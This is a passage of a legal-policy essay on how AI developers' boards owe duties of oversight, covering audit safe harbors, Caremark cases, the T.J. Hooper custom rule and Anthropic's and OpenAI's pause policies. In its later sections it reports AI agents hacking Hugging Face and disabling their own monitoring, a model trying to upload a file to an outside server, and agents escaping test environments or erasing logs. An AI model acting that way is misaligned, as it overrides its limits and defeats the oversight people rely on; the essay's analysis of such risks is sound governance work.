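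The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its witness argued that auditors lacked objective standards, so a registry would lead to inconsistent audits. The enacted law partly reflects this concern by requiring auditors to follow recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

### Promises that no statute requires

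The Associated Press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor under such an accord has only the powers the company agrees to give it, so the terms of its appointment matter more than its title.

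Earlier that month, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator working inside the developer could watch a training run and raise an alarm before there is a finished model to sell, a chance that a yearly auditor would probably miss.

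An evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year may come to see the risks as they do, and the developer can end the evaluation by withdrawing the evaluator's security pass. To be independent, the evaluator would need a contract that the developer can't cancel over an unwelcome finding, and permission to report such findings to the board and a regulator.

### Whether an audit should protect the developer from lawsuits

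A safe harbor is a procedure that protects a decision-maker from liability, wholly or in part, if he follows it. Section 141(e) already works like one for directors. SB 813 began as an attempt to create one for AI developers, and its drafts contain three different answers to how much an assessment should count in court:

1. In a 2025 draft, certification by an approved private body was an affirmative defense. A developer sued over an injury could defeat the claim by proving that the body had certified the model at the time. Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield".
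2. A later draft created a rebuttable presumption. The court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, and the injured person could have overcome the assumption with evidence.
3. The enacted law has neither. An audit that follows one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm.

The final version therefore leaves no liability shield for a plaintiff to overcome. A jury can give a thorough audit a lot of weight and a shallow one very little, and the plaintiff can use an unfavorable audit against the developer. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards is not enough on its own to make a developer liable, but this does not give a careless developer immunity.

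Supporters of a shield can argue that ordinary liability discourages testing, because a developer that tests and finds a danger creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can read to the jury. With a shield, testing would help the developer in court. Developers could also learn what the law expects before a release, rather than from a jury after an accident, when the danger looks obvious. That matters most to small companies, which one large judgment could bankrupt.

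A liability shield rewards a developer for meeting the standard but removes the financial reward for doing better. Suppose a certified model still has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage, and another $1 million of testing would halve that chance. The tests would cut the expected damage from $5 million to $2.5 million. A developer that must pay for the damage would order them, but one with complete immunity might not, because it would save nothing in damages.

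This would matter less if the standard were demanding and kept up with the technology. California's agency has until 2028 to publish its first criteria, and developers will have released several generations of models by then. The Chamber's objection to the registry is also an argument against a shield, since immunity for meeting a standard makes little sense if nobody has agreed on one. For now, the enacted rule seems better, though a presumption might become reasonable once assessors have a record of catching dangerous models.

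A shield would make no direct difference at the third grade of harm, where nobody is left to sue. Its effect on the worst dangers would depend on whether the testing it encourages for smaller accidents also reveals the larger ones.

### How much a clean report proves

A favorable report is evidence of safety only if the assessor would probably have written a different one about a dangerous model. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a good assessor passes 90% of safe models and mistakenly passes 20% of dangerous ones. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

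(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

Suppose the developer privately hires five such assessors and shows the board only a favorable report. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes a dangerous model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

| Source of the pass | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good assessor | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
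| The best result from five good assessors | 67% | Almost 100% | 7.0% |
| An assessor who passes nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the pass is worthless as evidence because the chance that the model is dangerous is the same as before anyone tested it. In the middle row, every assessor was honest and competent, but the pass still lost most of its value as evidence because the developer chose among the assessors.

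A court or a board should therefore count an assessment as evidence of care only under conditions that make a mistaken pass unlikely and give the directors a chance to use the result:

- The assessor's fee doesn't depend on the result, and the board has asked about other business that the assessor hopes to win.
- The developer discloses every assessor it hired for the model, including those whose reports it didn't use.
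- The assessor tested the version that the developer will release, had enough time and access to look for failures, and listed what it couldn't examine.
- The report addresses the danger itself. A certificate that the developer followed its own rules is evidence only that it followed them.
- The directors received the report while they could still refuse, and they questioned the assessor about its limits.
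- The assessor is free to correct the developer in public, or at least before a regulator, if the developer misrepresents the findings.

Even if all of these conditions were met, the directors would still have to justify accepting the remaining risk, which the assessor can help them estimate. If a dangerous model had a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone, a pass from the good assessor would leave a risk of 2.4% × 1%, or 0.024%. That is slightly more than the 0.02% per decision that would keep the total risk over 50 decisions to 1%.

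A failed assessment should count for more than a pass. With the same good assessor, a fail raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 47%. More than half of the failed models would be safe, so the directors could reasonably ask for a second assessment, but not release the model while they waited for it.

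## Blue Bell, Boeing and the duty to monitor safety

Directors can use a safety assessor's report only if the report reaches them. Delaware law addresses this through the oversight duty, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company and to heed the warnings it produces. The Court of Chancery set out the duty in *Caremark* (1996), and the Delaware Supreme Court endorsed it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006).

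Directors can breach the duty in two ways. They can completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems to them, or they can have a system but consciously fail to monitor it or ignore its red flags, meaning signs of serious trouble. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million because its employees broke a law on reporting suspicious transactions. The shareholders still lost their suit, because the board had put many procedures in place to prevent such violations.

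Delaware courts treat a director's neglect of safety as disloyalty, not just a lack of care, if she knows she is not doing her job. Even if she gains nothing personally, she is acting in bad faith, and nobody can serve a company loyally in bad faith. Exculpation clauses therefore do not protect her, as Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out. But the shareholders have to prove bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough. The *Caremark* opinion called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

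### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries made ice cream and little else. In 2015 its products gave eight people in Kansas and Texas listeria, a bacterial infection, and three of them died. The company recalled everything, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its shareholders' stakes, and one shareholder sued.

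In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) describes what the shareholder found in the company's records. Inspectors had seen condensation dripping into ice cream cartons in 2009, and a spider and its web near the ingredients in 2010. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. The board's minutes mention none of these results. The directors' only recorded discussion of food safety before the recall was in September 2014, when the vice president of operations told them that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board met on 19 February 2015, six days after Texas officials had notified the company of more positive tests, but it first discussed listeria on 25 February, two days after the first recall.

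The trial court dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside auditors, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Strine, then its chief justice, wrote that the manual and audits showed only that managers were nominally following certain rules. The directors had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report to them about it. He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold ice cream. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor such a risk, he wrote, but they must at least try to monitor it.

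Strine's opinion also shows why a board can't let managers choose what safety information it receives. Blue Bell's directors heard about one good audit in 2014 but none of that year's ten positive tests for listeria. A developer that shows its board only the best of five safety assessments would mislead it in much the same way.

### Two lawsuits at Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let most of the suit proceed. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), her ruling relied on the absence of any board committee responsible for airplane safety and of regular safety reports to the board. The D&O Diary (2021) explains that she applied both branches, because the directors had allegedly failed to set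 up a way to oversee safety before the first crash and had allegedly ignored red flags between the crashes. The shareholder adviser ISS considered the first crash itself a red flag about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software.

The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings both came at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would establish a breach. Neither court held a trial or found that any director had acted in bad faith.

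Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which Lieff Cabraser, a law firm for the investors, calls the largest cash settlement of an oversight suit in a Delaware court. Insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, because shareholders bring such suits to recover the company's losses. Boeing also agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

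In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet because Boeing workers had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case. The table shows what had changed; its first two columns give the shareholders' allegations.

| | Blue Bell before the outbreak | Boeing before the second crash | Boeing, 2022 to 2024 |
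|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee on safety | None | None | At least 23 meetings |
| Regular safety reports to directors | None | None | At every board meeting |
| Reports of serious incidents | When managers chose | No regular system | Within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable |
| Harm | 3 deaths | 346 deaths | 8 minor injuries |
| Result of the motion to dismiss | Suit proceeded | Most of the suit proceeded | Suit dismissed |

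The monitoring system that Boeing adopted to settle the first lawsuit helped its directors win the second by showing that they were trying to monitor safety. How much safer it made the planes is less clear. It didn't catch the missing bolts, and Zurn noted that much of the reporting to the board had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. After the accident, federal regulators alleged 97 instances of noncompliance.

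### Legal duties and business risks

The oversight duty is much stronger when the danger involves breaking a law. *Citigroup* concerned a business risk, the chance of losing money on mortgages. In 2022, the Court of Chancery extended Chandler's reasoning to computer security. Hackers had corrupted a software update from SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of thousands of its customers, including several federal agencies. The plaintiffs could not point to a law that required the missing precautions, so the court treated the amount SolarWinds spent on guarding against criminals as a business decision. It dismissed the claim, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

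Zurn quotes the reason for this distinction: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." If a legislature has forbidden something, directors have no discretion to allow it, so a court can hold them to the law without substituting its judgment for theirs. Where no law applies, a judge would have to decide after the loss how much risk had been reasonable, which Chandler thought courts do badly.

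Under that approach, a risk of human extinction that no statute addresses would be a business risk, in the same category as a fall in house prices. This result is hard to defend morally, but it follows from the cases. Calling the risk "mission critical" might not change the result, since the SolarWinds court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for online service providers but still dismissed the claim.

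The court said that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that it was possible to imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith led to liability. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, argues that some AI applications could plausibly be that case. The argument is strongest against a board that knows its models might cause a catastrophe and deliberately sets up no way of hearing about it. As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim over AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

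Some dangerous conduct is already illegal, even without an AI statute. SolarWinds was the victim of a break-in, but a developer whose own agents enter another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may face claims that it broke the law itself. The developer's directors would struggle to describe a second such incident as an ordinary business risk.

### What the new AI statutes add

Directors of a Delaware company covered by California's SB 53 must make a good-faith effort to find out whether the company meets the law's requirements on catastrophic risk. According to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, the statute applies to developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades the company's internal controls. They must also periodically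 send a state agency summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models internally.

But the statute brings the danger within the directors' oversight duty only to the extent of the statute's own requirements. Suppose a developer finds a 1% chance that a model it uses internally will cause a catastrophe. If the directors learn that managers left this finding out of the summary for the state and do nothing, the directors have ignored a red flag about a violation of law. If the managers report the 1% accurately and the directors let the work continue, the company has met its duty to report.

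SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and Illinois's SB 315 will do the same from 2028. Citigroup's internal standards did not bind its directors, but under these statutes a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Directors who knowingly approve a release that the framework forbids therefore lose the protection of the business judgment rule. The same reasoning applies to any duty that New York's RAISE Act imposes on a developer.

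This also gives developers a reason to promise less. Directors risk liability if they knowingly exceed a precise limit on danger that their company has set, but they can more easily argue that they complied if it promised only "appropriate safeguards." A legislature could remove that incentive by setting the limit itself.

Stanford Law School cautions that shareholders could not win a suit just by showing a failure to report under SB 53, because they would still have to show bad faith. Directors whose lawyer never told them about the statute would be in a better position than directors who heard the advice and ignored it. The first branch is supposed to stop boards from staying ignorant to protect themselves, but a board can satisfy it with a fairly modest monitoring system.

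### What an AI developer's board should monitor

The system Boeing adopted after the crashes is a useful model for a frontier developer. A committee of independent directors would be responsible for catastrophic risk, and at least three of them would understand how developers build and test AI models. The committee would need the right to question safety staff without the chief executive present. A developer could probably lawfully leave catastrophic risk to an audit committee that also handles the accounts, but that committee would have less time for it.

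Boeing's committee met about once every six weeks. If incidents happen at random, a committee on that schedule would hear about each one three weeks late on average, unless someone reported it between meetings. A model could go from testing to release in that time. The timetable below therefore depends partly on events.

| Report to the committee | When | Boeing's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Known dangers, and how close each model is to the company's limits | Every meeting | Register of safety risks |
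| Test results, including failed and unfinished tests | Before a large training run, at set points during it, and before internal use or release | No direct counterpart |
| Escapes, unauthorized access and deception of testers | Within 24 hours | Reports on accidents and faults in service |
| Staff concerns and complaints of retaliation | Every meeting, and at once if urgent | "Speak Up" program |
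| Compliance with AI statutes and the company's framework | Every quarter, and before each release | Yearly report on compliance risks |

Managers must send the reports to the committee whether or not they think the reports matter, because managers' discretion kept the listeria results from Blue Bell's board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of research who learns that a model has begun erasing the logs of its own changes would therefore have to tell the board.

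A red flag has to be fairly specific. Zurn looked for reports that put Boeing's directors on notice of continuing violations of law or "a risk of serious corporate trauma". A newspaper column saying that AI might kill everyone would probably count for as little as the column about a housing bubble did in *Citigroup*. Even a chief executive's public warning about extinction would show mainly that the board knew of a general danger. Stronger red flags would include a test in which the model due for release exceeds the company's own danger threshold, an agent that escapes its test environment, and an engineer's credible complaint that managers skipped a required test. A second incident from the same cause would be stronger still, because the directors would know that the repair had failed.

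Directors have to respond to a red flag, but the law doesn't require the response to work. Zurn cites an earlier ruling that an attempt to fix a problem generally isn't bad faith merely because it fails. If a board hears that an agent has escaped and orders new controls, and another agent escapes a month later, the directors are probably safe from liability if they were really trying. That rule is reasonable when a company can correct a defect after a small accident, but it's a poor one when the error is irreversible.

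### A dangerous decision that breaks no law

Suppose a developer has all of this in place. The committee reads every report, and the testers estimate a 2% chance that a new model will cause mass deaths. The directors question the testers for three days, conclude that the profits justify the risk, and approve the release. No statute forbids the release, and the developer's own framework allows it.

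A shareholder would struggle to win an oversight claim. The first branch doesn't apply because the board had a monitoring system. The second doesn't fit well either, because the directors took the warning seriously and made a decision about it. Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill* explains that the business judgment rule covers actions, not omissions. Approving the release is an action, unlike failing to monitor, so a court would normally defer to it. In Zurn's account, directors who believe they are reasonably performing their duties in the stockholders' best interests don't face oversight liability.

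Directors who accept a 2% chance of mass deaths could still honestly believe that the release serves the stockholders, because in the earlier example of a developer worth $1 trillion, the company gained on average even at a 5% chance of disaster. That belief would answer a plaintiff's argument, which might tempt a judge, that no director could accept so extreme a risk in good faith. The oversight duty can stop a board from avoiding knowledge of the danger, but it leaves an informed board free to accept the danger unless a law forbids it.

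The duty may still change some decisions. Directors who have read a clear warning can't later claim ignorance, and some will reject a release they would have approved without the report. A regulator could also examine the minutes, provided it has the power to demand them before the release.

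## The T.J. Hooper, Anthropic's pause pledge and the excuse that others do the same

A board that knowingly accepts a danger often defends itself by saying that its competitors accept it too. It may claim that the whole industry works this way, so the company can't have been careless. It may also claim that a rival would release a similar model anyway, so holding back would protect nobody. An American court addressed the first claim in The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about tugboats.

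### Two tugs without a weather forecast

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three barges of coal from Virginia to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale caught them the next day off Atlantic City, 60 or 70 miles farther north. The last barge in each tow sank, but both crews survived.

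The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast every morning and evening, and the one on the morning of the 8th mentioned rising winds. One master heard a similar report, saw his barometer falling and put in at the Breakwater, and three other tows followed him. The evening forecast was worse. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed both because their radios, which belonged to the masters personally, didn't work. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in if he had heard a forecast like the evening one.

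Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with radios. The others relied on their crews, if they thought about it at all. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit did not accept this as an excuse. He agreed that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a new device. He wrote that courts must decide what care requires because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

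Hand didn't need to go that far to decide the case. He found that the trade had no custom about radios, since only some tugs had them. He wrote that when some people have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say "that they were right, and the others too slack". One careful company's practice was therefore enough to count against its competitors.

### What an industry's habits prove

Custom is still useful evidence. If one company already takes a precaution, its competitors can hardly claim that the precaution is impossible or ruinously expensive, or that nobody knew of the danger. Hand noted that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. He also valued the four tows' decision to stay in harbor as the opinion of impartial experts who had faced the same weather.

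An industry's failure to take a precaution proves much less than taking it would, because the industry may skip it for reasons that have nothing to do with prudence. Suppose a working radio costs $100 a year and lowers a tug's yearly chance of losing $100,000 in barges and coal from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average loss of $1,000 a year, so it is well worth buying. But if the tug's owner expects to pay only 5% of any loss, the radio saves him just $50 a year, and he doesn't buy it. Every other owner makes the same calculation, so no tug carries a radio. Hand's court upheld a decree that made each tug jointly liable with its barge for the lost coal, and liable for half the loss of the barge itself, which gave owners a much stronger reason to buy a radio.

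A frontier developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has a similar reason to take too little care. If all developers skip an expensive test, that may show only that none of them would pay for most of the damage from a catastrophe.

There are still good arguments for following custom. A practice shared by hundreds of tug masters has been tested in many storms, and a judge may know nothing about the sea. Custom also tells people before an accident what the law expects, so a jury can't invent a precaution afterward. In *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), a federal appeals court cautioned against finding, without good reason, that a whole boatbuilding trade had lagged. Courts rely on custom especially heavily when judging doctors, but even there it is not always decisive. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court in Washington State found eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient a routine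 pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not require the test for people under 40.

These arguments are weaker for frontier AI, where only a few companies set the custom and a new model may have abilities none of them has dealt with before. Developers also can't learn from failures, as tug masters learned from sunken barges, when the only way a practice can fail is by killing everyone.

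### Custom in tort and in fiduciary law

When injured people sue in tort, American courts generally treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the test of it. Custom protects a company's directors much better when shareholders sue them. If the boards of four rivals have all made the same decision, a shareholder will find it very hard to prove gross negligence. A company that follows industry practice could therefore be liable to the people it injures while its directors owe the shareholders nothing.

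Custom is a weaker defense for trustees than for directors, because a trustee must also choose investments that suit the purposes of the particular trust. Putnam would not have approved lottery tickets for the widow's fund in *Amory* even if every trustee in Boston had been buying them.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, apply the tugboat case to AI developers. They argue that voluntary standards can already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and a good standard is evidence of what is reasonable. A developer that ignored a widely respected standard for testing models could therefore face a negligence claim even if no statute required the tests. By the same reasoning, following the standard wouldn't always be enough, since the body that wrote it might also have been slow to adopt needed precautions.

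### What frontier developers customarily do

The clearest custom among frontier developers is to publish a safety framework. In it, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, promises to test its models for them, and sets out the safeguards it will add when a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In a post on the policy's latest rewrite, Anthropic (2026) writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, so in some places the custom has become law.

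It is harder to find out what developers do in practice. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices and testing as highly opaque, which leaves most of the checking to the companies themselves or to testers they hire. A court could learn whether a tug had a radio by looking in the wheelhouse, but outsiders cannot easily see how long a developer tested a model or which warnings it overruled.

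One of the few direct comparisons between a framework and a company's practice comes from the company itself. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic methods of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The missed deadline probably did, but a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but without similar reviews from its rivals, nobody can say whether it did better or worse than the industry custom.

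Some safeguards resemble the radio more closely. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, and that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers. If a terrorist used another developer's unprotected model to make such a weapon, that developer would struggle to argue that classifiers were unavailable or too expensive.

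A deeper problem is that the customary tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, developers have more powerful models, so a developer could follow the industry's best practice and still not know whether the model it is releasing is dangerous.

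### OpenAI's answer to California

When California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded much as the tug owner had. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He made this statement to the press, not as a legal defense, and no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

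The challenge he meant is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's instructions or goals. He is probably right that it is widespread. The Vanguard USA reports that Cohere, another developer, said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. But the gale off New Jersey was widespread too, and the four tows at the Breakwater avoided it. Even if every developer faces the same danger, some may guard against it better than others, and perhaps none guards against it well enough.

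California's complaint is mostly about how OpenAI guarded its tests. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI called the attack evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards" and said it would test agents in more isolated environments. That suggests better precautions were available, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was careless before the attack, because a company can learn from an accident it had no good reason to expect.

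In his less famous ruling on the barges, Hand accepted that a gale may open weak seams that no inspection could have found, and said this was why a barge needs pumps. On one of the lost barges, the coal broke through a temporary partition and blocked the pump. If misalignment is also a flaw that developers can't reliably find, they have more reason to contain and monitor their models, and they need monitoring that the models can't disable. California's complaint notes that OpenAI's internal agents were able to disable their monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

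OpenAI could support its claim with evidence that developers with the best containment had suffered similar escapes. The state counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, but that number means little without comparable counts from other companies, which may have contained their agents better, run fewer tests or reported less. Even if nobody could contain such models, a developer could still put off the test until someone could, just as the tug masters could have waited out the gale in harbor.

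### What Anthropic promised about pausing

A company that waits loses ground when a rival keeps going. Anthropic's policy is a useful example because the company first promised to pause, then explained why it would no longer promise to do so in every case.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaces its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. It also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which would treat a model as having crossed a danger threshold unless testing showed that it was far enough below it.

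Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
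| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A careless rival is close behind | No delay |

The last row isn't in the policy but follows from the other three. It matters most here, because a careless rival makes the world more dangerous and means a developer loses more by pausing. The promises to delay are also limited to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines roughly as models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

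Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the responsible one will lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In its accompanying post, Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites the research organization RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had influenced the decision.

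### Whether the change broke a promise

thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the change, replies that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

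Anthropic changed its pause pledge openly, before it reached the higher danger levels, and it rejected the easier option of defining the missing safeguards so loosely that it could always comply. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set the company back against its competitors, and people outside the company had reason to rely on it then. If a steward can withdraw a limit as soon as competition makes it hard to keep, the limit is closer to a statement of intent.

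Anthropic says that the promise, while it lasted, led it to develop better classifiers, because staff had to treat them as a requirement for launching a model. Version 3.0 replaces part of that pressure with public goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them.

Later revisions have softened the change a little. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which it says was always true. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, the company goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy doesn't cover. A board can satisfy that wording by considering a pause and rejecting it, but it can't later claim that the policy left it no choice.

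### OpenAI's clause on rivals, and coordinated pacing

OpenAI has a comparable clause in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce publicly that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

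OpenAI's condition about the rival is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because the rival must already have acted. Anthropic's policy requires only that Anthropic can't show it has a clear lead. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the rival, but that requires little if the rival is reckless. Suppose a good set of safeguards stops 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a system that stops 20%. OpenAI could let its own figure fall to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. The main limit on OpenAI would then be the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

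In September 2026 the heads of both companies called for something better than reacting to each other. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that the industry coordinate how quickly it advances and that countries cooperate. Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier, ANI reported. Their agreement matters because each had given the other a reason to hurry. But the only step either promised to take alone was to host embedded evaluators, and neither said his company would slow down if the others refused.

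### How much risk one more release adds

The claim that a rival would do it anyway is partly quantitative. Suppose a developer's new model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and there is a 90% chance that a rival will release a similar model with the same risk. If the developer holds back, the risk from the rival is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%.

What the developer's own release adds depends on whether the two models would fail for the same reason. Both companies might use a training method that has a 2% chance of producing an uncontrollable model, whoever uses it. The danger then has one shared cause, and a second release doesn't make it any worse:

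With own release: 2%

Added risk: 2% − 1.8% = 0.2 percentage points

The failures might instead be independent, as they would be if each model could escape only through a mistake in its own developer's security. The world is then safe only if neither fails:

With own release: 1 − 0.98 × 0.982 = 3.76%

Added risk: 3.76% − 1.8% = 1.96 percentage points

The same decision adds almost ten times as much risk in the independent case. A steward who thinks the two cases equally likely should take the average, about 1.1 points. The table shows how the result changes with the chance that the rival goes ahead.

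| Chance that the rival releases | Risk added if the cause is shared | Risk added if the causes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 points | 1.98 points |
| 90% | 0.20 points | 1.96 points |
| 99% | 0.02 points | 1.96 points |

If the causes are independent, the rival barely matters, and the developer is responsible for nearly all of its own 2%. An agent's escape through a hole in one company's test environment looks like such a case. The excuse is much better if the cause is shared, but then it depends heavily on the estimated chance that the rival will go ahead. A developer that wants to proceed can shrink its calculated added risk to a fifth by raising that estimate from 50% to 90%.

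The smallest plausible answer may also be too large to accept. An added risk of 0.2 percentage points is ten times the earlier example's limit of 0.02% per decision. If the catastrophe were human extinction, that added risk would mean an average of 16 million deaths among the 8 billion people now alive.

Anthropic also argues that a careful developer at the frontier can make its rivals safer, a benefit this calculation leaves out. Suppose the careful developer stays in the race and develops safety methods that cut the rival's risk from 2% to 1%. If the causes are independent, staying in lowers the total risk only if the developer's own model carries a risk below about 0.9%. At 2%, releasing its model would do more harm than its research would prevent. If the cause is shared and the research halves the danger for both companies, staying in reduces the total from 1.8% to 1%. So the argument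 can be sound, but only if the developer is much safer than its rival or has research that the rival will use.

### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose two developers each believe the other is 90% likely to release, and that the danger has a shared cause. Each calculates that its release adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, decides this is acceptable, and goes ahead. People now face a 2% risk that would have been zero if both had refused, and each board can truthfully say it relied on a reasonable forecast of what the other would do.

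If the causes are independent, the total risk grows quickly as the number of developers increases. Ten releases at 2% each carry a combined risk of 18.3%. The tenth developer could correctly point out that the risk was already 16.6% before it decided anything, but that doesn't explain why it should be allowed to add the other 1.7 percentage points.

The forecast also depends partly on the developer's own influence, so a steward can't simply treat the rival's decision as fixed. A rival may be 90% likely to release because it expects the developer to do the same. If the developer's refusal would lower that chance to 60%, the risk without its release falls to 1.2%, and with a shared cause, going ahead adds 0.8 percentage points rather than 0.2. Refusing could instead make the rival hurry because it expects larger profits, though the rival may also feel less pressure and take longer over its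 tests.

When two people separately start fires and either fire alone would have burned down a house, each can say that the house would have burned anyway. American courts generally hold both responsible, because otherwise the owner could not recover damages from either. A developer that points to a rival is making a similar excuse, and it is even weaker if the rival has not yet released anything.

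### What a developer still owes

A steward may sometimes be right that refusing would achieve little. Even then, he has duties that follow from the assumptions he needs to reach that conclusion.

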